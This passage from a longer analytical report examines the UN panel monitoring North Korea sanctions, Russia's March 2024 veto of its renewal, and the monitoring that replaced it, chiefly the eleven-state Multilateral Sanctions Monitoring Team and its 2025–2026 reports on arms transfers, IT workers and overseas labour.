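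In 2023 one of the panel's reports leaked to the press before it reached the Council, and Chinese officials said this raised doubts about whether panel members respected confidentiality. The complaint was fair, since a company can hardly answer a newspaper story about a report when it has not yet seen the final text. Some panel members also questioned whether the panel had the authority to write separate reports on missile launches, according to Security Council Report.

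By then the Council itself could agree on very little. After a closed meeting in September 2023, Albania proposed that members agree on lines for the press about North Korea's weapons programmes. According to Security Council Report's *November 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), China and Russia would apparently accept them only if they also mentioned US military exercises in the region, and the members dropped the idea.

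### Was the panel biased?

Before the vote in March 2024, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the experts had been reduced to "reprinting biased information and analyzing newspaper headlines and poor quality photos". His foreign ministry called the panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's enemies, as reported in NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an 'obedient tool' of North Korea's foes*.

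Penton-Voak concedes that the panel relied on Western information. But he says the experts corroborated it themselves and repeatedly asked Russia and China for information of their own, and that neither offered any practical help. The last claim goes slightly too far. The panel's March 2023 report prints a Russian reply that gave a little information about trade in 2022, when Russia was not publishing its customs statistics. According to the reply, horses, food, flour and medicines had gone from Russia to North Korea.

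His answer is convincing about the panel's method, since in the *Shundlli* case the panel tested a government's list against tracking data and company records. It is less convincing about which cases the panel pursued. If nearly all the tips come from one group of states, investigators can check every tip honestly and still spend most of their time on the targets those states care about. Five of the seven reserved seats also went to the United States and its allies. Russia and China could have corrected the imbalance by sending better leads, but neither had much reason to help expose a trade in which their own citizens took part.

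Some of the panel's faults also had nothing to do with bias. Penton-Voak complains that obsolete computers prevented even basic analysis. He says many of the experts were diplomats and fairly senior former officials rather than trained investigators. He would have recruited people for their skills regardless of nationality and had them step aside from cases involving their own countries. He also blames the UN for failing to enforce the impartiality clause in its contracts.

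Penton-Voak is not a neutral witness, because he lost his post in a dispute among the permanent members. Lopez recalls that in 2023 China insisted the panel could not survive unless its British coordinator was replaced. NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* also reports that he was forced out. But the former member who spoke anonymously to Reuters also thought that important pieces were missing from the reports, and the dispute itself is evidence of the pressure Penton-Voak describes. A year before the panel closed, one permanent member could already use the panel's coming renewal to have the coordinator removed.

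### Arms for Russia

Lopez thinks a photograph of a train did much to turn Russia against the panel. From September 2022, US officials said publicly that North Korea was sending Russia ammunition for its war in Ukraine. In January 2023 they released images that they said showed a delivery of infantry rockets by rail. Russia and North Korea denied the transfers.

The panel's March 2023 report covered the matter in two short paragraphs under the heading "Unconfirmed reports". The experts had examined satellite images of a train that crossed from Russia into North Korea on 18 November 2022 but drew no conclusion about its cargo. Even so, one expert added in a footnote that any assessment was premature. The text was very cautious, but according to Lopez it angered Russia.

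The September report added the case of Ashot Mkrtychev, a Slovak citizen whom the United States had sanctioned that March. The US government accused him of trying to arrange for Russia to receive more than two dozen kinds of North Korean weapons and munitions in exchange for commercial aircraft, raw materials and other goods. Russia called this "unsubstantiated insinuations" in a written reply. The panel reported both sides and kept the case open.

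By March 2024 the panel had much more information. The annexes to its final report trace the movements of two merchant ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*. Governments told the panel that the *Angara* was a known ammunition carrier and had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to the Russian port of Dunay. On 12 September 2023 it delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility. Other material indicated that the ship had carried explosives and that trains had taken the cargo on to a military supply site near the front in Ukraine.

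The panel could not prove that the containers held weapons, because nobody had photographed the inside of one. The route is still strong evidence that they did, because a civilian cargo would have little reason to pass through a naval facility on its way to an ammunition depot. Green and colleagues point out that the report also mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system.

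Three weeks later Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, which left the experts about a month to work. In that month, three of them travelled to Ukraine and inspected the remains of a missile that had hit the city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an independent group that traces weapons, had examined the debris eight days after the strike. *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024), the group's report, identified the missile as North Korean, probably one of two models that North Korea calls the Hwasong-11A and Hwasong-11B.

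The UN experts agreed in a 32-page report to the 1718 Committee dated 25 April. They concluded that the debris came from a Hwasong-11 series missile and that its presence in Ukraine broke the arms embargo. They found no evidence that Russia had made the missile. The public learned of these findings through another leak, which Reuters reported in *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024).

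The experts were more careful about who had fired the missile and from where, since they could not establish either independently. Ukraine's data on its path pointed to a launch from Russian territory, and the experts wrote that if Russian forces had controlled the missile, this would "probably indicate procurement by nationals of the Russian Federation". They were right to make that conclusion conditional, because Ukraine is a party to the war. But the missile had hit a Ukrainian city under Russian attack, and it is hard to think of anyone other than Russian forces who could have launched it from inside Russia.

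The debris was physical evidence of the kind the *Angara* case lacked, although it could not show what had been in the containers. TASS, a Russian state news agency, cited a UN source to dispute the report, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024). The experts' mandate ended on 30 April, five days after the date on their report, so they had no time to answer or to look for the launch site.

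## The veto of March 2024

Talks on renewing the panel began on 26 February 2024, when the United States, the Security Council's "penholder" (lead drafter) on North Korea, sent the other members a first draft. According to Green and colleagues, members had been speculating since late 2023 that Russia would object, but they did not know whether it would veto the renewal.

### Five drafts in a month

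Security Council Report counts five drafts. All Council members discussed the text on 1, 7 and 14 March. On 15 March the United States put its third draft "under silence", meaning it would count as agreed unless someone objected by a deadline. China and Russia objected. The United States negotiated with each of them and tried again with a fourth draft, but both objected again on 21 March. The United States then scheduled a vote on a fifth draft for 22 March, but postponed it shortly before the meeting to allow more time. No new draft followed, so the Council voted on the fifth on 28 March.

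| Request | Made by | Result in the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the panel's midterm report | China | Report kept but made confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members |
| Have the 1718 Committee endorse reports before the Council receives them | China | Left out |
| Have the Committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90 | China | Accepted |
| Make the sanctions expire every year unless the Council renews them | Russia | Left out; the Council would review the sanctions by 30 April 2025 |
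| Confirm that the panel may report on single incidents, such as missile launches | South Korea | Reduced to keeping the Committee "informed" of breaches |

China gained more from the talks than Russia did. Green and colleagues explain that the United States, Japan and South Korea accepted fewer public reports because published findings about Chinese companies had annoyed the Chinese government. The three countries hoped that China would then press Russia not to use its veto, or at least vote for the draft itself and leave Russia isolated.

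The concession would have delayed the panel's public reporting. The panel had described the *Shundlli* case in a midterm report. Under the new draft, governments would have heard about such a case in a briefing, but banks and insurers would have had to wait for the final report the following spring. The panel would also have faced another renewal vote within a year. TASS's *Russia vetoes extension of mandate of UN experts on sanctions against DPRK* quotes a clause under which the Council would have reviewed the mandate and decided on a further extension by 24 March 2025.

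### What Russia asked for

Russia's main demand was an expiry date for the sanctions. They had none, so Russia could not end them by itself, but it could end the panel. It therefore offered to let the panel continue if the other Security Council members agreed to the expiry date.

This was a poor exchange for the United States. The panel would have gained one more year, but in the spring of 2025 Russia could have ended both the panel and the sanctions. By refusing, the United States risked losing only the panel. Even a government that valued the panel highly had reason to refuse, since a panel is of little use without sanctions to monitor.

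Russia had a genuine grievance. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting on 28 March, the Russian representative said that only North Korea faced open-ended sanctions with no provision for changing them. The resolutions do allow the Council to ease the sanctions, but the United States, Britain and France can each veto this.

However, Russia and China had done little to test this. Their own draft on humanitarian relief dated from October 2021. The US representative said in a debate two weeks after the veto, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *69th plenary meeting* (2024), that the two countries had held no consultations on the draft for more than two years.

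He also called Russia's position an ultimatum that would end either the panel's investigations of Russia or all the sanctions. That was somewhat overstated, since an expiry date would have ended the sanctions only if Russia had cast another veto a year later. But Russia was already telling the Council that the sanctions were out of date, so other members had good reason to expect a second veto.

A narrower compromise might have been possible, such as expiry dates only for the measures that hurt civilians most. Security Council Report's account of the talks mentions no such proposal from either side. The review in the final draft committed the Council to a discussion, but Russia's representative complained that the text still lacked the honest review his government had requested. Britain's representative rejected the claim that the United States had ignored these requests.

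### The vote and the arguments

Russia cast the only vote against the draft on 28 March, and China abstained. Russia's representative argued that the situation around the Korean Peninsula had changed fundamentally and now affected Russia's security. He said the sanctions had neither achieved their aims nor encouraged dialogue, and that they placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He also said the panel dealt with trivial matters and had become a weapon of the West, and that his delegation saw no "added value" in its work.

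His criticisms of the sanctions are a weak argument for closing the panel. The sanctions would remain binding without it, and anyone who wanted to ease them would need evidence of the harm they did. Brazil's representative later told the General Assembly that the panel's regular reports on the humanitarian situation had been a constant reminder of the need to improve the sanctions. He thought the panel's closure was a loss even for North Korea.

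The claim that the panel added nothing is also hard to reconcile with Russia's offer to keep the same experts for another year, under the same rules, if the sanctions received an expiry date. The panel's faults cannot have been decisive if Russia would have accepted them in exchange for an expiry date.

China's representative said that sanctions were not an end in themselves and should not be "set in stone or be indefinite". He argued that they had increased tension and hurt civilians. He supported an annual review and asked members to consider Russia's proposal. In the UN summary, he does not criticize the panel's work, although China had spent a month trying to restrict the panel's reporting.

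According to Green and colleagues, Russia's demand for an expiry date appears to have surprised Chinese diplomats, who said they lacked the leverage to stop the veto. That may be true, but they also had little reason to try hard. Once Russia had decided to vote no, China could not change the result, and by abstaining it could support Russia's argument about sanctions while leaving Russia with the blame for closing the panel.

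Other members thought the real reason was Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons. France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States made this charge in their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024). They said that Russia had chosen to silence reporting on its own violations, and that this was the second panel, after the one on Mali, that it had closed because of growing military ties with the government concerned. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

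Russia and North Korea denied the arms transfers, according to Dawn's report on the vote. Russia's representative also said the United States had no right to lecture anyone because it had used its own veto four times in five months over Gaza. That complaint about consistency was reasonable, but it was irrelevant to whether Russia was buying the weapons.

### Could the Charter have stopped Russia from voting?

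Canada's representative told the General Assembly that Russia should have abstained under Article 27, paragraph 3 of the UN Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on certain Council decisions. In *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, Kato (2025) stresses that the rule binds permanent members too and has become more significant since Russia invaded Ukraine. If Russia had abstained, the draft would have passed by 13 votes to none.

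The rule covers decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a related provision on regional arrangements, but not coercive measures under Chapter VII. This limit was a compromise made when the UN was founded. The United States and the United Kingdom had wanted to stop members from judging their own cases even when the Council was considering coercion, and the Soviet Union had resisted any weakening of the veto.

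The Council had created the panel in resolution 1874, which Czechia's representative described in the same debate as a Chapter VII resolution. A decision to renew the panel most naturally falls under the same chapter. Canada could have replied that Chapter VI has its own article on investigations and that renewing a team of experts coerces nobody. But the panel existed to support coercive measures, so that argument would have been hard to win.

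It is also unclear whether Russia was a party to a dispute as the Charter uses the term. The panel had collected evidence about Russia, but its task was to monitor how every state carried out the sanctions. If being under suspicion were enough to make a state a party, China would also have had to abstain, because the panel was investigating coal deliveries to Chinese ports. Any elected member whose shipowners or banks appeared in a report might have had to abstain too.

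Even a good legal case would have faced a procedural obstacle. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. A permanent member can claim that this preliminary decision is substantive, and then veto it. Some lawyers argue that the veto cannot apply at this stage, because the rule would then never bind a permanent member. The Council has never voted on the question.

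A member also has to object in time. In 1976, after France vetoed a draft about its own dispute with the Comoros over the island of Mayotte, several members questioned its right to vote. The Council's president said they should have raised the matter before the vote. The UN summary of the meeting on 28 March 2024 records no such objection, and Canada, which was not on the Council, did not raise the point until two weeks after the vote.

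Permanent members once followed the rule. In 1947, for example, the United Kingdom abstained on drafts about its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel, where mines had damaged British warships. The practice faded after 1960. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, describe a much stronger case for abstention than the panel vote. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft on the referendum in Crimea that urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" peacefully, which is the language of Chapter VI. No Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine complained about neglect of the rule only months later, in a general debate on working methods.

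The other permanent members also have little incentive to revive the rule, since someone could later use it against them. The rule probably did not apply to the panel's renewal, and even if it had, the Council would have been very unlikely to enforce it.

### The General Assembly debate and the last month

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The Council sent the Assembly its report on the vote the same day, and the Assembly met on 11 April, with Russia taking part. *The 68th and 69th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2024), from the Office of the President of the General Assembly, lists 55 delegations that spoke, four of them for groups of states.

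Many speakers condemned the veto and praised the panel, though some said its investigations lacked impartiality. Slovenia, an elected Council member, said it had made difficult concessions in the talks to save the panel. Cuba criticised the sponsors of Council drafts for forcing votes while members still disagreed about the content. The US representative denied that his government had rushed, citing six weeks of negotiations. The vote came 31 days after the first draft.

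Kenya's representative criticised both Russia and the United States. He said losing the panel would weaken the binding force of Council decisions, because states would lack the information they needed to comply. He added that the United States had done similar damage by calling a recent Council resolution on Gaza non-binding.

The debate could not reverse the veto, because the 2022 rule requires the Assembly to discuss a veto but gives it no power to override one. The only formal product was a summary and a transcript for the Council. The debate had practical value because the panel still had 19 days left. Brazil and Kenya urged the Council to use that time to try again for a compromise. Brazil's representative warned that otherwise members would have "no shared document and no shared facts" on North Korea. Austria and Canada said that if the Council failed to act, the Assembly should consider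 acting itself.

Davenport reports that Russia's ambassador promised an alternative resolution that would update the sanctions. Green and colleagues write that in April Russia suggested it might propose renewing the panel after all, but dropped the idea after finding little support. The experts stopped work on 30 April.

### What explains the veto

The panel's findings about Russia came at an awkward time. Its last report, with the evidence on the *Angara*, came out on the day of the second round of talks. As a member of the 1718 Committee, Russia would normally have seen the report before publication. The claim that these findings caused the veto is an inference, because Russia has never said so and nobody has published internal Russian documents on the decision.

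Many diplomats concluded that Russia had intended to veto the renewal all along. Green and colleagues think the demand for an expiry date looked designed to fail, because the United States could never accept it. South Korea's representative called this a familiar tactic and said Russia had left no room for compromise.

Some facts point the other way. Russia did not announce a veto at the start of the talks, and several members believed until nearly the end that its demand was an opening bid. Russia had also vetoed tougher sanctions in 2022, before US officials first accused it of buying North Korean ammunition, so its objections were not new. Its approach in April is a little odd if it only wanted the panel gone, because it had already achieved that. But Russia lost nothing by making the approach, and it may have wanted to shift some of the blame.

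It may not matter much whether Russia's demand for an expiry date was sincere. The sanctions include a ban on North Korean arms exports, so an expiry date would have let Russia remove the rule it was accused of breaking. If the other members refused, Russia could remove the investigators instead. A government buying North Korean weapons would have benefited from either outcome, which also explains why Russia had so little need to compromise.

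Russia therefore seems most likely to have vetoed the panel's renewal mainly to protect itself, but also because it opposed the sanctions. Closing the panel could not keep the arms trade secret, because the United States had published its own images and independent investigators had examined missile debris in Ukraine. But it did prevent further findings backed by the UN's authority, which Russia would have found harder to dismiss.

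Canada's representative went further and described the veto as a backroom deal in which Russia protected North Korea in exchange for weapons. He gave no evidence of an agreement about the panel, and the two governments' interests were close enough that Russia could have cast the veto without one.

### 2017 and 2024 compared

| | Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2017 | Panel of Experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
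| Party with most to lose from the findings | Syria, Russia's ally | North Korea and Russia itself |
| Timing of the veto | First veto two days before a major report, last veto on the day the mandate ended | Three weeks after a major report, 33 days before the mandate ended |
| Russia's condition for renewal | New working methods and another look at earlier findings | An expiry date on the sanctions |
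| Russian draft put to a vote | Yes; four in favour | No |
| Votes for the drafts Russia vetoed | 11, 11 and 12 | 13 |
| China's vote on those drafts | Abstained each time | Abstained |

The difference in Russia's conditions matters most to anyone trying to preserve an investigative body. In 2017 Russia's written demands mostly concerned how the JIM worked, so the JIM's supporters could offer changes to site visits and reporting. In 2024 Russia's central demand concerned the sanctions themselves, so no change to the panel could have met it. Malta's representative argued that members should discuss the sanctions separately from the panel's renewal, much as Egypt's had argued in 2017 for separating the JIM's renewal from its findings. Both were right about how a renewal ought to work, but Russia had leverage only while the two questions were linked.

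In 2017 Russia was shielding an ally, so even a generous reading of the Charter's abstention rule would hardly have applied to it. By 2024 the panel was collecting evidence about Russia's own ports and ships, which makes self-protection easier to infer as a motive for the veto.

The evidence from 2017 is better in one respect, because Japan put a 30-day extension to a vote and Russia vetoed it. In 2024 most members would have accepted a technical rollover, according to Malta's representative, but nobody put one to a vote. A short rollover without the US draft's other provisions would probably have failed too, but the vote would have shown more clearly whether Russia objected to the terms of the renewal or to the panel's survival.

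China had more at stake in 2024 because the panel had investigated Chinese ports and companies. China abstained, as it had on the JIM, even though it had obtained some of the changes it wanted. A more accommodating text did not win its vote in either case.

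## Monitoring North Korea without the UN panel, 2024 to 2026

The sanctions on North Korea remain in force, and the 1718 Committee still reports to the Security Council every 90 days. But since the panel ended on 30 April 2024, the Committee has had no investigators of its own and depends on what governments choose to tell it.

The North Korea sanctions committee also had no chair for much of 2026. Council members have to agree each year on who will lead their committees. In 2025 they did not agree until May, and Greece chaired the North Korea committee. By August 2026 they had still not agreed on that year's chairs, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, describes the delay as the longest ever. The dispute was over the committee for the Iran sanctions,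 according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). China and Russia consider those sanctions permanently lifted, but the three Western permanent members do not.

Under a rule the Council adopted in 2024, quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, the Council's president takes over the committee chairs' duties in January if members have not agreed on chairs by then. The presidency rotates monthly, and this arrangement continued well beyond January. According to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China, whose ports the panel had investigated, was likely to brief the Council on the North Korea committee in May.

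The lack of a chair probably does limited damage, because the Committee can act only if all 15 members agree, whoever leads it. It still does routine work. On 13 November 2026 it amended one entry on its sanctions list, according to the UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But a Council president who holds the post for one month can hardly press governments about unanswered questions, and the Committee no longer has experts to do it.

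### A team of eleven governments

On 16 October 2024, 11 states announced that they had formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the monitoring outside the UN. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team's stated purpose is to help enforce the existing UN sanctions by publishing information about breaches.

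Most of that information comes from the 11 governments. The team has also used material from international organisations, civil society groups, private companies and public sources, in a mix that varies by report.

Outsiders know much less about how the governments agree on a text. The team's steering committee first met in Washington on 19 February 2026, after two reports had come out. Security Council Report suggests that members could make the team more credible by explaining how it operates. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether one government can keep a finding out of a report, as the Russian and Chinese experts could on the panel.

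The team has been more open about how it treats the states it names. Before publishing its report on overseas workers in September 2026, it contacted 35 countries, nearly all of those it intended to name, and gave them a chance to respond. It printed replies that gave substantive new information or described action the country had taken. It also offered public credit in later releases to countries that investigate or send workers home.

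That gives a government some reason to cooperate, but it is a narrower right of reply than the panel offered. The panel printed China's denial about the *Hung Bong 3*. Under the MSMT's rule, the team could have left it out because it described no action and gave little new information.

### Arms and troops for Russia

The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), came out on 29 May and took up the investigation that the panel had been unable to finish. The panel had traced containers but could not prove what was in them. The MSMT reported that North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related equipment since September 2023.

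Its other main figures were:

- up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition, in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024;
- at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, which Russia then fired at Ukraine;
- more than 200 vehicles, including self-propelled guns and rocket launchers;
- more than 11,000 troops in late 2024, and more than 3,000 others between January and March 2025.

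In return, according to the MSMT, Russia supplied at least one Pantsir air defence vehicle, jamming equipment and far more refined oil than the UN limit allows. It also gave North Korea data on the missiles' performance, which helped North Korea improve their guidance.

The report includes satellite images of containers at ports and at an ammunition depot, a map of the ships' routes, and photographs of North Korean weapons on a Russian train and on the battlefield. But the team attributes nearly every important number to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". Readers have to trust a government they cannot identify, which may well be one that arms Ukraine.

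Some of the claims can be checked against other evidence. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that works from public data, estimated that Russian ships carried 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The MSMT printed this estimate beside its own figure of 9 million in a single year. The two don't strictly conflict, because the Centre counted fewer types of ammunition and the MSMT gave a maximum. In March 2026 the Centre put the total since mid-2023 at 8 to 11 million rounds, which makes the MSMT's figure look like the top of the plausible range.

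The evidence on missiles is stronger. Conflict Armament Research, which had identified the missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024, examined the remains of four more that August. One had parts marked "113", which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, the missile went from a factory to a Ukrainian target within about eight months.

The claim about troops is the best supported, because North Korea and Russia both acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. A South Korean state institute later counted 21,000 soldiers in four deployments by December 2025.

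The introduction differs in tone from the panel's reports. In it, the MSMT wrote that Russia had sought to close the panel to prevent independent scrutiny of its actions. That is probably right, but the panel's formally independent experts would have found it hard to publish such a judgement about a Council member's motives.

### Hackers and IT workers

On 22 October 2025 the team published its second report, on cybercrime and on North Koreans who do remote IT work under false identities. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the 11 governments said that North Korea was stealing and fraudulently obtaining billions of dollars for its weapons programmes. They also urged the Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure, so they did not regard their team as a full replacement.

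38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* is the most detailed independent review. It describes three stages the MSMT identified in the workers' method. Workers first build a false identity, often with forged credentials and a bought freelancer account, then apply for jobs through brokers or to industries that check new staff poorly, and finally move their pay abroad through payment companies, cryptocurrency and informal dealers. The MSMT estimated that a worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month.

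The team also found that some of these workers had probably taken part in thefts. In 2024, thieves stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game with tradable digital tokens, by exploiting the code that controlled its funds. The MSMT thought the thieves might be North Korean IT workers. They then struggled to move the money, which 38 North takes as a sign that they were capable programmers but inexperienced launderers, unlike North Korea's specialist hacking units.

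A 38 North reviewer praised the report as one of the most detailed accounts of the subject, but thought it treated IT workers too much as a branch of the hacking operation. Many of these workers mainly earn wages, and stopping wage fraud requires different measures from stopping theft. The reviewer also found that the report listed many laundering techniques without showing how they connect, so officials could not tell which intermediaries mattered most. Poorer countries, with few analysts, would have the most trouble using it.

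38 North criticizes the analysis but does not dispute the underlying facts. The criticisms are still serious for a body that can only publish, because a government that cannot work out what to do with a finding will probably do nothing.

By July 2026, Argentina, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam had taken what the MSMT considered meaningful steps, according to Greig (2026) in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*. Argentina opened a money-laundering investigation and froze assets, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. None of the four belongs to the MSMT, so its findings had some effect outside the group. Greig mistakenly calls the MSMT's study a UN report, and the MSMT may benefit from that kind of confusion.

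### Workers abroad

In 2017 the Council told all states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (16 September 2026), estimates how many are still abroad.

| | Estimated number of workers |
|---|---|
| China | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Russia, end of 2025 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| All other countries (total minus China and Russia) | 600 to 1,280 |
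| Total, in at least 17 countries | 35,600 to 101,280 |

On these estimates, at least 98 per cent of the workers are in two countries, both permanent members of the Council. The total would hardly change if all the other countries the team contacted sent their North Korean workers home.

The team found that Russia uses student visas to disguise North Korean workers, some of whom build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. The number of North Korean workers in China fell by 10,000 to 20,000 between 2023 and 2025 as workers went home, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 per cent of the workers' wages.

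The MSMT estimated that the government earned $450 million to $800 million from this labour in 2025. If there were only 35,600 workers, the lowest estimate, each would have had to bring in more than $12,600 to reach even the lower figure. But the team puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year, and wages in China are often lower. Either there are well over 35,600 workers, or a minority of highly paid IT workers brings in much of the money.

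An independent study supports the account of conditions in Russia. Global Rights Compliance, a legal organisation, interviewed 21 North Koreans on building sites in three Russian cities. According to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea’s Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026), they earned about $800 a month, of which the state typically took about $600 before further deductions. They worked 12 to 16 hours a day. The sample is small, but its figures for pay and confiscation are close to the MSMT's. The article also gives an estimate of more than 100,000 workers in 40 countries, which is at or above the top of the MSMT's range.

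### The sanctions of October 2026

In October 2026 Australia, the EU and the United States imposed new sanctions over North Korea's overseas workers, cybercrime and military cooperation with Russia. On 12 October the EU sanctioned three people and four entities. Ten European countries outside the EU, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the EU's decision, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

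In the *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (Global Affairs Canada, 2026), dated 28 October, the 11 MSMT states and the EU said that the new measures built on the team's reports. This is limited evidence of the reports' influence, because two of the three sanctioning powers belong to the team and could have acted on their own intelligence without publishing anything. The reports were more useful to countries that lack such intelligence and might want to adopt similar measures.

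National and EU sanctions also apply only where the laws of those who impose them apply. Adding the same people and entities to the UN list would oblige every state to freeze their assets, but the 1718 Committee cannot add them without Russia's and China's agreement.

### How the MSMT compares with the panel

| | Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Security Council resolution, renewed each year | Joint statement by 11 governments |
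| Membership | Eight experts, one from each permanent member | 11 states, without Russia or China |
| Independence from governments | Formal, though some experts blocked findings | None; governments are the members |
| Access to information | Could ask every state to cooperate, but many did not reply | Members' own intelligence, plus private and public sources |
| Frequency | Normally two reports a year on the sanctions as a whole | Three reports in its first two years, each on one subject |
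| Legal standing | UN body reporting to the Council | No UN status |
| Acceptance by other states | Unanimous renewals until 2023 | Some Council members doubt its authority; a few outside states have acted on its findings |

The MSMT's main advantage is that Russia cannot close it or edit its reports. Governments that withheld intelligence from the panel also have less reason to do so now. The MSMT's first report gives shipment counts and weapons totals far more specific than anything the panel published about the arms trade.

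Having only like-minded members also makes the MSMT's findings easier for China to dismiss. When the UN panel's Chinese expert let a finding through, China could not easily call it a Western invention. No MSMT member has a national interest in challenging claims against Russia or China, so mistaken claims against them are more likely to go uncaught.

The team's choice of subjects also reflects its members' priorities. None of its first three reports is about the sanctions' effects on ordinary North Koreans, which the panel covered regularly. Nor has the team published a report on the coal trade or oil transfers at sea, which took up much of the panel's time. It has promised to cover other violations later, but because each report covers one subject, a shipping company may go years without scrutiny. A bank that used to check ship names twice a year now has no regular source to check them against.

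The MSMT's lack of UN status matters most inside the Council. According to Security Council Report, some members appear to feel that the team has less authority than a body the Council had mandated. Security Council Report suggests admitting more states to the team and holding informal Council meetings on its findings. The team presented its second report at an open briefing at UN headquarters in January 2026. On 30 April, two years after the panel closed, the Council heard from the head of the Open Source Centre at a public meeting on North Korea. Private researchers can put evidence before the Council, but only when enough members want to hear it, and they cannot require any state to cooperate.

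New members would give the team more authority only if they were not close partners of the current ones. Another European state would add little. Brazil or Kenya would make the team much harder to dismiss, because both defended the panel in 2024 while criticising Western policy. Either might also ask for reports on the sanctions' humanitarian effects, and the current members would be wise to agree.

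The United States apparently thinks the model is worth repeating. Russia and China ended the independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2026 (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States then began to seek a multilateral body to monitor those sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

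### The objections of North Korea and Russia

North Korea rejects both the team and its findings. Five days after the report on overseas workers, its foreign ministry called the MSMT a "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference, according to Hou (2026) in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*. The ministry also called the report a fabrication and a breach of the UN Charter, according to Cho (2026) in the Korean-language article *North Korea objects to report on "illegal dispatch of workers"*. The ministry said the MSMT had misrepresented ordinary, mutually beneficial economic cooperation between North Korea and other countries.

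The last part is hard to reconcile with the charge of fabrication, because it defends the cooperation instead of denying it. The legal argument is also weak, because the MSMT claims no power over anyone and nothing in the Charter stops governments from publishing what they know. Employing North Korean workers, by contrast, breaks binding Council resolutions.

After the October statement, the ministry tried a different argument. Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Western countries lacked the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions". This argument is stronger, because it is hard to measure how much faster the weapons programmes would have grown without sanctions.

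Russia and China object to the policy that the MSMT serves. According to Security Council Report, they blame the United States and its allies for tension on the peninsula, have argued for easing the sanctions on humanitarian grounds and have blocked Council statements on missile launches. Russia's complaint in 2024 that the panel was a tool of North Korea's enemies would fit the MSMT better, since every member is a partner of the United States. This is a good reason to be cautious about the MSMT's unsourced numbers and its choice of targets, but not to dismiss its findings on missile debris and workers' pay, for which independent researchers have found similar evidence.

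### Did evasion grow after the panel closed?

In June 2026 the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group based in Seoul, and Data Desk, a British research group, published a study of North Korea's coal and mineral exports. They alleged that this banned trade had accelerated since the veto of March 2024. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) gives their main figures:

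| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large ships seen at five North Korean ports | 783 | 3,756 |
| Of these, at Nampo, the main coal port | 554 | More than 3,000 |
| Visits by sanctioned ships to foreign ports | 4 | Up to 25 |

The researchers counted ships on satellite images, analysed tracking data and drew on 22 interviews with former prisoners, escapees and former officials. The nearly fivefold rise in sightings is too large for a small error to explain.

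It is much less certain that the ships carried coal. The count includes every cargo ship able to carry other goods, such as iron or weapons, and Nampo is the country's busiest port. A ship waiting at anchor can appear in several images. If satellites photographed the ports more often in 2025 than in 2019 and the researchers did not correct for this, sightings would rise even if traffic stayed the same.

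South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025. The Citizens' Alliance calls this a bare minimum because that much coal would fill fewer than 40 bulk carriers, at about 39,000 tons each. But this comparison shows that the estimate is too low only if a good share of the ships in the images were large and loaded with coal, and the ship count alone cannot establish that.

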